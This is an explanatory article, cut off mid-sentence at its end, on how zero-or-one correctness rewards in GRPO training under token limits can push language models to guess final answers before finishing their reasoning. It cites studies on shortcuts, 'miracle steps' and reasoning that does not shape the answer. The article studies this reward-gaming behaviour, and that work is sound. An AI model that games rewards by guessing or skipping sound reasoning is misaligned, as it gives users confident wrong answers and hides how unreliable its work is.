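# How zero-or-one correctness rewards encourage guessing when a model's output length is limited

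## Reinforcement learning from checked answers under a token limit

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes out some reasoning and then a final answer, the program compares that answer with a known correct one, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. Developers also limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each response. A response that reaches the limit before giving a final answer gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. The model can therefore gain from guessing, which here means giving a final answer before completing the reasoning that would support it.

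Mathematics is the usual testing ground because the final answer is often a single number. Unit tests can check code, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a formal-verification toolchain as the checker. Most of the work described below trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and DeepSeek-AI used it to train a well-known reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes GRPO as the leading approach.

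### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of questions. The model writes a group of responses to each question, picking every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. Eight responses per question is common, and is the default in one version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) also uses eight, with 16 questions per update and 50 updates, for a total of 6,400 responses. That is a small run compared with one by DeepSeek-AI, which sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps.

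Next, a program finds the final answer in each response, usually in a box the prompt asked for, and compares it with the reference. Simple checkers compare the two strings, while better ones test whether the expressions are mathematically equal. Neither kind scores the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, stress that models often reach a correct answer through inaccurate or incomplete reasoning, and such a response earns the full 1. They argue that training still favours sound reasoning on average, but their proof assumes that sound and complete reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

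The step ends with the update, a small change to the model's parameters that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. GRPO limits the size of each update. With the usual setting, for example, it stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen from 0.01 to 0.012.

### The advantage

What decides the direction and size of the push is the advantage, which measures how far a response's reward lies above or below the average of its group:

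advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's average reward as the estimate, which saves memory and computation.

If a question has eight responses, of which one is correct, four are wrong and three reached the token limit, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.331. The advantages, which add up to zero, are (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, for the correct response and (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38, for each of the other seven.

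The update makes all seven unsuccessful responses less likely, even though their reward is zero. GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a response, so if one of the three unfinished responses contains a good argument that needed another 500 tokens, every step of that argument also gets an advantage of −0.38.

The lower reward doesn't have to be 0. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, has a basic reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Our group of eight would still get +2.65 and −0.38, because subtracting the mean cancels any shift in the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. With only two reward levels, the result depends only on which responses get the higher one.

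More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, each correct response gets √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer outcome always gets the value with the larger magnitude. With four correct out of eight, these values are +1 and −1. With seven correct, each correct response gets +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. The division multiplies the gaps from the mean by about 3 in our 1-in-8 group, but by 2 in an evenly split group. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves the division out, so the correct response in our example gets +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. Chen and Li train with this variant. Both versions give the same signs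 and treat wrong and unfinished responses equally.

A second correction by Liu and colleagues does affect that equal treatment. The original GRPO formula averages the update over the tokens of each response, so it penalizes a long failure less per token than a short one. It divides the same −0.38 among 4,096 tokens for a failed response that fills a 4,096-token cap, and among 500 for a wrong answer of 500 tokens. It also reinforces short correct responses more per token than long ones. Dr. GRPO and DAPO both drop this per-response averaging but replace it differently.

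### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026). The rewards then provide no signal for changing the model, and the computation used to generate the eight responses is wasted. This happens often. If the model gets a question right one time in eight, eight independent responses will all be wrong about 34% of the time. If it never gets the question right, this kind of training gets no signal from that question, as Liu and colleagues note.

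To fix this, DAPO discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, which requires extra responses. Zhang and colleagues report that training a small mathematics model this way took 7.6 million responses. GRESO, a method that tries to predict the uninformative questions and skip them, took 3.3 million and reached practically the same average accuracy (47.8% against 47.7%).

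Groups in which every response fails matter most here. Wrong answers and unfinished responses both receive a reward of zero, and neither a group of eight wrong answers nor a group of eight unfinished responses changes the model.

### Why there is a limit, and what happens at it

The main reason for a cap is to save time and compute. Generating the responses is often the slowest part of training, according to Hugging Face, and it gets slower as responses grow. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a paper on training models to judge code, reports that generation took more compute and throughput fell as responses got longer. The few longest responses cause most of the delay. In a simple set-up, the update has to wait until every response in the batch is complete, so one very long response can hold up hundreds of short ones. Some models also have a built-in limit. Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues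 trained can handle at most 4,096 tokens, question and response together.

Token caps vary widely. Shao and colleagues used 1,024 tokens in 2024, and DAPO allows 20,480. DeepSeek-AI began with 32,768 and doubled the cap after 8,200 steps, at which point the model's performance and response length both jumped. The company attributes the jump to the higher cap, which would mean that even the lower one had been limiting the model's performance.

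Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches the token limit, which can break off the text partway through. If Hugging Face's sample reward code finds no boxed answer, it substitutes an empty string, which does not match the reference, so the response scores 0. A response may also state its answer and then continue until it reaches the limit. In the evaluations of *GlyphBench* (2026), a playground for training language models, such a response can still count as correct. The term "cut-off response" here covers only responses that reach the limit without a final answer. Developers can also score cut-off responses in ways other than giving them a plain 0.

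How often responses hit the cap depends on how long the model would reason without one. *PAEC* (2026) tests a training method under a cap of 3,072 tokens, chosen to save computation, and about one response in ten hit that cap at the start of training. Chen and Li used two Qwen models that reason at much greater length. With a cap of about 4,000 tokens and no intervention, these models ended without an answer on 88.0% to 99.2% of problems, depending on the model and the problem set.

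Training tends to reduce the share of responses that reach the token limit. In PAEC, over-length responses become fewer during training. In GlyphBench, the share of responses reaching a cap of about 32,000 tokens fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Accuracy also rose in GlyphBench, so the responses did not simply get shorter and worse. But the share of cut-off responses can fall either because the model reasons more concisely or because it guesses earlier, and the share alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

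*DARTS* (2026), on speeding up this kind of training, compares the lengths of correct and incorrect responses to the same question and finds two patterns. For some questions, the correct responses are shorter and the longest ones are wasted. For others, the long responses are the good ones, and the short ones often come from superficial errors or premature conclusions. A cap applies to both kinds of question, so it can cut off good responses as well as wasted ones.

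### Three outcomes and how to count them

A response under a token limit can end with a correct answer, a wrong answer, or no answer. The binary reward gives the last two the same score. Ordinary accuracy does too, and Chen and Li object to this because withholding an answer and presenting a confident mistake have very different consequences for the person relying on the model. Distinguishing the three outcomes takes several measures. We can illustrate them with an invented test in which a model attempts two questions four times each.

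| Sample | Question A (correct answer: 12) | Question B (correct answer: 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (correct) | 7 (correct) |
| 2 | 12 (correct) | 7 (correct) |
| 3 | 12 (correct) | 5 (wrong) |
| 4 | 12 (correct) | cut off, no answer |

- Pass@1, or single-sample accuracy, is the chance that one sampled response is correct, with cut-off responses counted as failures. Here it is 6 out of 8, or 75%.
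- Coverage is the share of responses that give an answer at all: 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.
- Precision is the share of the answers given that are correct: 6 out of 7, or about 86%.
- Net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with all responses in the denominator: 75 − 12.5 = 62.5.
- Solve-all is the share of questions that the model gets right in every sample. Only question A qualifies, so it is 50%.
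- Majority voting takes the most frequent answer to each question and checks only that. It picks 12 and 7, and scores 100%. The cut-off response has no vote.

Majority voting can still produce the correct answer when a few scattered attempts fail, whereas solve-all requires every attempt to be correct. The gap between voting and pass@1 can be large. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-AI's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a pass@1 of 77.9%, and voting raised that to 86.7%.

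Pass@1 equals coverage times precision (here 0.875 × 0.857 = 0.75), so it can rise while precision falls if coverage rises enough. Suppose the cut-off response in the table had ended with a wrong answer. Pass@1 would still be 75%, but coverage would rise from 87.5% to 100%, precision would fall from 86% to 75%, and the net score would fall from 62.5 to 50.

Real figures can be far more lopsided than the invented ones. Chen and Li tested Qwen3-8B, one of their two models, on 500 mathematics problems before they trained it. Under the cap of about 4,000 tokens, it answered 7.6% correctly and 0.4% wrongly, so coverage was 8% and precision 95%. With twice the tokens, it answered 35.4% correctly and 0.8% wrongly. Nearly all of its failures at either cap were unfinished responses.

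## Why a zero-or-one reward favours guessing near the token limit

Under a zero-or-one reward, a wrong answer and a cut-off response both earn 0. If a guess has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so any guess with q above zero earns more on average than a cut-off response. Zhang and Zuo (2025) conclude in *GRPO-LEAD* that a model under pressure to finish within a limited length gains more from guessing than from giving no answer. Converting rewards into advantages does not change this ordering.

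### The stopping rule

Partway through a response, the model has another option, which is to keep reasoning and hope to finish. Let f be the chance that it finishes before the token limit, and a the accuracy of its answers when it does finish. Continuing then earns f × a on average, since an unfinished response earns nothing. Answering now pays more when

q > f × a

Suppose a response has few tokens left. An answer given now would be right 10% of the time. Continuing would finish in time 10% of the time, and the answer would then be right 80% of the time. Answering now earns 0.10 and continuing earns 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, so the guess pays more, even though finished reasoning is eight times as accurate. Over 1,000 such responses, the two choices look like this:

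| | Answer now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 20 |
| Cut-off responses | 0 | 900 |
| Pass@1 | 10% | 8% |
| Precision | 10% | 80% |
| Net score | −80 | +6 |

The binary reward depends only on the first row. Twenty more correct answers outweigh 880 more wrong ones, because the wrong ones cost nothing.

With these accuracies, guessing and continuing have the same expected reward when f, the chance of finishing, is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. When f is 50%, continuing has an expected reward of 0.40, four times that of guessing. The rule therefore favours reasoning while plenty of tokens remain, and favours guessing only when the limit is close or the problem needs far more tokens than the limit allows. If there were no limit and the model always finished eventually, f would be 1 and the condition for guessing would become q > a. Guessing would then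 have the higher expected reward only if further reasoning made the answer less accurate, and the two would tie if reasoning made no difference.

The rule assumes the model must guess now or not at all. A model that could track its remaining tokens would do better to keep reasoning until it had just enough left for a guess, then guess only if it had not finished. If those late guesses were also right 10% of the time, this would earn 0.08 from the finished responses and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 from the guesses, for a total of 0.17. But a model without a running token count can only estimate when to stop reasoning, and guessing even a few tokens too late earns nothing, so it has a reason to guess somewhat early.

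### How training finds the guess

The model can learn to guess without calculating any of this or intending to guess. Because sampling is random, some responses to a question end sooner than others, and a few of those give an answthat their reasoning does not yet support. When such an answer is right, the training update raises the probability of the tokens in that response, including the ones that ended the reasoning early.

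If half of a model's responses to a hard question reach the token limit and the other half end in a guess that is right 8% of the time, accuracy over all responses is 4%. *F-GRPO* (2026) lays out the usual set-up, in which the responses in a group are independent samples with the same chance of success. A group of eight therefore has no correct answer with probability 0.96⁸, or about 72%. Those groups don't change the model, so everything it learns from this question comes from the other 28% or so, which contain at least one correct guess.

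A typical group with one success might contain four guesses, one of them correct, and four cut-off responses. As in the earlier one-in-eight example, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The advantages of the four guesses add up to 2.65 − 3 × 0.38 = +1.51, and those of the four cut-off responses add up to −1.51. Guessing becomes more likely overall and running out of tokens less likely, although three of the four guesses were wrong. Groups with no correct response don't reverse this effect.

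The push towards guessing depends on the other responses in the group. If all eight responses are guesses and one is correct, the advantages still sum to zero, so training favours the correct guess over the other seven but doesn't clearly push towards guessing itself. If one response finishes its reasoning and gets the right answer while every guess fails, the guesses get −0.38, the same as the cut-off responses. Over many groups, training favours whichever behaviour succeeds more often, which is the same comparison as in the stopping rule.

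Some models write that they are gambling. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) quote one that wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing and checking an answer. They examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers came from shortcuts such as numerical search, incomplete enumeration or guessing. These figures are probably underestimates, because the automatic judge missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified, although it also wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

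Those percentages are not rates of guessing. In one of the shortcuts, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, so it estimated their size and multiplied nearby candidates until the product matched. That bypasses the number theory the question was meant to test, but the answer is certain. Ren and colleagues also studied models that were already trained and didn't vary the training, so their results can't show that a binary reward caused the shortcuts.

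### Some answers are easier to guess than others

The value of a guess depends heavily on the form of the answer. A model that knows nothing about the question has the following odds of guessing correctly.

| Answer format | One blind guess is right | At least one of eight is right |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 99.6% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
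| Complete proof | practically never | practically never |

A random guess on a four-way multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, so continuing to reason is worthwhile only if it gives the model a better chance than that. Even if its finished reasoning is always right, the model needs a more than 25% chance of finishing. A proof, by contrast, has no short final answer to guess, because the proof is itself the answer. If a checker demands a complete proof, a model that stops halfway gets 0, just as it would if it ran into the limit.

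Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, give a formula for the chance that flawed reasoning still ends at the right option. Let n be the number of options, w the weight of blind guessing, and s the chance of choosing the right option for other bad reasons, such as crossing out implausible alternatives. The chance is

(1 − w) × s + w / n

Suppose a model answers four-option questions by guessing blindly half the time and by elimination the other half. If elimination finds the right option 60% of the time, the model will be right 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 42.5% of the time. Adding options lowers only the accuracy of blind guesses, while more tempting wrong options lower the accuracy of elimination.

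Because models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by luck, the developers of two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, removed these questions from training or rewrote them as open-ended questions. Guo and colleagues think this goes too far. They trained models on questions with two options and tested them on questions with ten. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% when the wrong option in training was the one it chose most often, and 49.4% when it was the one it chose least often. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 47.0% and 39.9%. So even questions with a 50% chance of a lucky guess can teach a model something useful, although training on ten-option questions led to higher scores (58.6% for Llama and 50.1% for Qwen).

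Models can also guess open-ended answers more often than chance would allow. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a 4-billion-parameter model state its final answer with no reasoning, and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the 2024 AIME, answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The correct answer is much more likely to be somewhere in the model's list than at the top of it, but a random pick from the list would still be right at least five times as often as a blind guess.

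Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some answers during its original training. They looked at solutions that jump to the correct result with no derivation, which they call miracle steps. For those problems, the right answer was in the top 64 in 83% of cases, compared with 63% for other correct answers with flawed reasoning. A model that has partly memorized an answer can guess much better than the size of the answer space implies. They write that when training rewards this shortcut, it is "reinforced rather than corrected". Partial reasoning can raise the odds further, for example by showing that the answer must be even or below 100.

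### The case that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues use a theorem to argue that training favours sound reasoning on average. They divide a model's responses to a question into those whose reasoning is sound, meaning logically accurate and complete, and all the others. The theorem assumes that the chance of a correct answer is higher when the reasoning is sound (α) than when it is not (β). It also assumes that the group of responses is large enough to give stable estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and that those rewards vary.

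If a share c of the responses has sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages approach

- (1 − c)(α − β) / σ for responses with sound reasoning, and
- −c(α − β) / σ for the rest.

The average advantage is positive for sound responses and negative for the others whenever α exceeds β. Suppose 30% of responses are sound, sound ones are right 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and the others 20% of the time (β = 0.2). The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation σ is about 0.49. Sound responses then get an average advantage of about +1.00 and the others about −0.43. A flawed response that happens to be right still gets a positive advantage, but the many flawed responses that are wrong outweigh it in the average. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen during training, which would strengthen the effect.

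They concede that the assumption α > β can fail. A model may have learned a bias in its original training that makes its reasoning wrong but happens to produce right answers, and the reward would then reinforce that bias.

Experiments by Wen and colleagues address a finding about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the correct answer. Training usually improves Pass@1, but as K grows, the untrained model often catches up with the trained one or even overtakes it. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model produce its existing solutions more often. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's correct answers are accidental. On a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, for example, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, made a second mistake, and still got the correct answer, 480.

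CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", counts a response as a success only if its reasoning and answer are both correct. Suppose a model gives four responses to a question, two have the right answer, and only one of those two has sound reasoning. Of the six possible pairs of responses, five include a right answer, so Pass@2 is 83%, but only three include the right answer with sound reasoning, so CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

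Checking the reasoning by hand would have taken too long, so another language model judged each response three times, and the researchers verified some of the hardest cases themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that DAPO's developers had trained. On ordinary Pass@K, the untrained model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late for the untrained model to have memorized them. The effect was smaller on two easier benchmarks, Math-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers.

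Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see when the improvement began. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose slowly from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

This is good evidence against any general claim that binary rewards teach models to guess. The judge was an imperfect 8-billion-parameter model, but the lead on the AIME held even when a response had to pass all three checks. But the trained model came from a run with a 20,480-token limit, so the comparison does not test what happens when most sound solutions are too long to finish.

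### When sound reasoning does not fit under the limit

The algebra in the theorem works for any division of responses into two types. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "sound" and "flawed" with "long" and "short", and conclude that if long responses are right more often, training will favour length. They use this to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training.

The same substitution works for "answer now" and "continue". In the example with success rates of 10% for guessing and 8% for continuing, if half the responses in a large group guess and half continue, the guesses get an average advantage of about +0.035 and the continued responses about −0.035. This difference is small, but on average it favours guessing in every such group. When the model has room to finish, the same mathematics favours sound reasoning.

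This breaks the assumption that α exceeds β only if a good argument that the limit cuts off counts as sound. In that case, α falls from 80%, the accuracy of finished reasoning, to 8%, the chance of finishing and being right, which is below the 10% for guesses. Wen and colleagues require sound reasoning to be complete, so the cut-off argument counts as flawed. On their definition the assumption holds, but it may apply to very few responses.

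Suppose one response in 100 fits sound reasoning under the limit and is right 90% of the time, while the other 99 are guesses that are right 4% of the time. On average, 100 responses will then include 0.9 correct answers from sound reasoning and nearly 4 from guesses, so about four in five rewarded responses are guesses. A sound response still gets a large advantage when it appears, but only about 8% of groups of eight responses will contain one. If sound reasoning never fits, the group has no example of it to reinforce, and training can only compare guesses with cut-off responses.

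Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyse how learning depends on the relative budget, which is the token limit divided by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. If a solution takes 8,000 tokens on average and the limit is 4,000, the relative budget is 0.5. As the relative budget approaches zero, successful responses become so rare that learning requires an enormous number of samples. Learning is most efficient when the limit is comparable to the typical solution length, and in their experiments the best range was 1.5 to 2 times that length. When the limit is much higher, learning remains stable but each round of training brings less improvement.

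A model that starts with too little room for its solutions may still improve. Under idealized assumptions about how solution lengths vary, the relative budget can be proved to grow steadily over rounds of training, because the model reaches correct solutions sooner. A few sound solutions that happen to be short could therefore teach the model to reason more briefly, so that more of its solutions would fit within the token limit.

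It is hard to know how far this applies to the binary reward. The reward in the theory is larger for earlier solutions, so it directly encourages brevity. A response also counts as correct if it reaches the desired answer within the limit, so the model could get there sooner either by reasoning more concisely or by guessing earlier. The theory also excludes problems the model has no realistic chance of solving.

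### What the reward does without help from the limit

Models can abandon reasoning under an answer-only reward for reasons that have little to do with running out of tokens. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) shows this with two puzzles where a program can check both the full solution and the final number. In Activity Scheduling, the model gets a list of activities with start and finish times and must choose as many as possible without overlap. In Longest Increasing Subsequence, it gets a list of numbers and must pick out the longest increasing series without reordering them. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, and the final answer is its length, 3.

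Every puzzle had between 5 and 16 items and exactly one best solution. Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates, using eight responses per question and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The binary reward depended only on the final number. They then drew 256 responses to each test puzzle and scored the number and the full solution separately.

On Activity Scheduling, training with this reward improved both the number and the list of activities. Majority voting gave the right number for about 68% of test puzzles, up from 24% before training, and exactly the right list for 34%, up from 0.4%. The reward never depended on the list, so the improvement in the lists supports Wen and colleagues.

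On the subsequence puzzle, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave only terse final answers. It stated the right length more consistently but remained poor at finding the actual subsequence. Alam and Rastogi tried to predict its answers from simple features of the input, such as how often one number is larger than the number before it. These features explained about 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and almost none in the untrained model's. The trained model more likely relied on shortcuts than solved the puzzle, because it still struggled to produce the subsequence. The 74% figure alone doesn't prove this, since several of the features approximate the true length and would also predict the answers of a model that solved the puzzle properly.

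They then tried to preserve the reasoning by giving 10% of the reward for correct formatting, including a section of written thought, and by raising the limit to 7,680 tokens. Responses stayed about as long as before training, but the model was still poor at finding the subsequence. Nearly every response now contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Rewarding the sequence itself worked much better, and majority voting then found the exact subsequence in 40% to 42% of puzzles, up from about 8%.

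The stopping rule may explain why the two puzzles had different results. When the limit is not a concern, reasoning is worthwhile only if it makes the answer more accurate, as it apparently did for scheduling. In the subsequence puzzle, the answer is a small number that rough features of the list predict well, so the model could score about as well without reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a similar split across 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut a model's reasoning short at successive points, forced an answer at each, and measured how much the probability of its eventual answer changed. If that answer was already just as likely near the start, the rest of the reasoning had little influence on it. They also asked a second model whether the reasoning alone, without the question, was enough to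 work out the answer.

Accuracy improved with training, but the influence of the reasoning fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency for the second model fell in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately did about 5 percentage points better on average than one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points ahead. So the binary reward preserved useful reasoning in many cases, but it gave the model no incentive to retain reasoning that didn't help.

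Mang and colleagues trained the same model twice with a 4,096-token limit, once with the binary reward and once with a score for how well the whole solution met a list of criteria specific to the problem. They then measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a 2024 AIME problem had both a correct answer and valid reasoning. The rate was 26.7% with the binary reward and 62.6% with the criteria, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Both runs had the same token limit, so it can't account for the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the binary reward made the reasoning worse than it was before training.

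A tight token limit gives the model a reason to give up even valuable reasoning. In the example with a 10% guess, finishing the argument would raise accuracy to 80%, and guessing earns more reward on average only because nine out of ten attempts to finish run out of tokens. A higher limit would reverse that choice, but it would not by itself make the model reason again on the subsequence puzzle, where the model had little to gain from reasoning.

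## The first measurements: more answers, higher accuracy, lower precision

A model that starts guessing can become more accurate on average but less reliable. Suppose a test has ten questions. Before training, the model gets five easy ones right 98% of the time and never solves the five hard ones, because its reasoning always reaches the token limit. Training teaches it to answer sooner. It now gets the hard questions right 15% of the time by guessing, but its accuracy on the easy ones falls to 92%, because it sometimes stops before catching a mistake.

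Pass@1 rises from 49% to 53.5% because five questions gained 15 points each and five lost 6 points each. Solve-all over eight samples falls from about 43% to 26%. An easy question with 98% accuracy is answered correctly in all eight samples with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. At 92% accuracy, that probability drops to 51%. The hard questions, at 15%, add almost nothing to solve-all, because 0.15⁸ is about one in four million.

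Precision can fall even further. If the 2% of failures on the easy questions were wrong answers, and the trained model always answers, coverage rises from 50% to 100%, but precision drops from 98% to 53.5% and the net score falls from 48 to 7.

Precision falls mostly because wrong guesses replace cut-off responses on the hard questions, while the solve-all rate falls only because the model does worse on the easy ones. If the model had still scored 98% on the easy questions and guessed only on the hard ones, pass@1 would have reached 56.5% and solve-all would have stayed at 43%. So evidence that a model guesses on hard problems doesn't prove that its solve-all rate has dropped.

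### Narrowing is a different effect

Research on this kind of training more often reports narrowing, where the model becomes more consistent on questions it could already solve but loses its occasional successes on others. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with Pass@K and found, as mentioned earlier, that untrained models overtake trained ones as K grows. With 128 attempts per question on the Minerva benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points.

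In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while Pass@256 steadily fell. They also found that after training, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy near 100% on more Minerva questions, exactly 0% on more, and 10% or 20% on fewer. In the guessing example, accuracy instead moves away from the extremes, from 0% up to 15% on some questions and from 98% down to 92% on others.

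In a second invented example, by contrast, the model starts at 80% on five questions and 10% on the other five, and ends at 98% and 0%.

| | Guessing: before | Guessing: after | Narrowing: before | Narrowing: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier questions | 98% | 92% | 80% | 98% |
| Five harder questions | 0% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 49% | 53.5% | 45% | 49% |
| Solve-all over eight samples | 43% | 26% | 8% | 43% |
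| Pass@8 | 50% | 86% | 78% | 50% |

Pass@1 goes up by about the same amount in both cases, but solve-all and Pass@8 move in opposite directions. Guessing tends to raise Pass@8, because the model now has eight chances to guess correctly on a question it never used to answer. A drop in Pass@K is therefore not a sign of guessing.

Because lucky guesses could distort their results, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This shows that the models could solve those problems, but not how many of their other correct answers were accidental. Wen and colleagues think that accidents account for much of the untrained model's advantage.

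The token limit probably had little effect on these results. Yue and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens in their own runs, which started from Qwen2.5-7B. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that this model finished 98% of its responses within about 2,000 tokens. Answering early does little for a model that nearly always finishes, so it makes sense that narrowing rather than guessing dominates there.

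### Why a binary reward does not protect variety

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, attributes narrowing to binary rewards giving every correct response the same score. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 6% of its responses, by method B in 3% and by method C in 1%, and fails in the other 90%. Training could produce a model that always uses method A or one that uses all three. Both would earn a perfect average reward of 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the more varied model.

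Some developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximizes

accuracy − β × divergence from the original model

where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much it counts. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks towards zero, the best possible result is the original model with its wrong responses removed. Each correct response would have the probability

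original probability / original chance of being correct

In the example, that chance is 10%, so methods A, B and C would end up at 60%, 30% and 10%. Accuracy would be perfect and the model would keep all its variety.

A real language model may be unable to reach that ideal, because it has to produce the right mixture one token at a time. It then has to trade accuracy against variety, and a small β gives accuracy much more weight. Dymetman compares two candidates for a case with three correct responses. The first keeps those responses in their original proportions and is correct 93% of the time. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. Once β is small enough, the second candidate is better under the training objective, because its 5-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its loss of variety.

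In a toy experiment, a model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model sees only the previous token when it chooses the next one, so it can't match the last token to the first by looking back. It can still produce a correct sequence by repeating its first token. With a moderately small β, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β half as large, 97% went to 000 alone. The ideal mixture would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, which the trained model almost never produced.

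Dymetman points out that the same model could have stayed much closer to the ideal mixture by one standard measure, but this more varied version was correct only about 39% of the time. A more capable model that could represent the ideal mixture also collapsed when training began with a very small β, so limits on what the model can represent were not the only cause. Starting from a moderate β reduced the problem. Dymetman describes the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

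This theory doesn't depend on a token limit. It divides responses only into correct and incorrect, so it can't predict whether a model will give a wrong answer rather than an unfinished one. It also counts a lucky guess as correct. A model could both narrow its range of responses and guess, for example by settling on one short routine that happens to produce the right number fairly often.

### How Zhang and Zuo tested their method

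Evidence on guessing near a limit first came from Zhang and Zuo, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In April 2025 they reported that GRPO with a binary reward improved pass@1 but lowered solve-all, and they attributed this to guessing. They made the same argument more cautiously in a September revision, and published the paper that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

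GRPO-LEAD is their proposed improvement to GRPO. They applied it to models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and used the smaller size for an ablation, a set of runs that shows what each part of a method contributes. The starting model was a Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It had 8,000 tokens for each response, which on difficult competition problems was often too few. Zhang and Zuo added three changes, one on top of another:

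1. A length reward, which pays more for a correct response if it is short.
2. Extra weight for hard questions, so that the rare correct responses to them have a larger effect on the model.
3. A penalty for wrong answers.

The length reward compares each correct response with the other correct responses to the same question. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than their average, its reward is

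exp(−αz)

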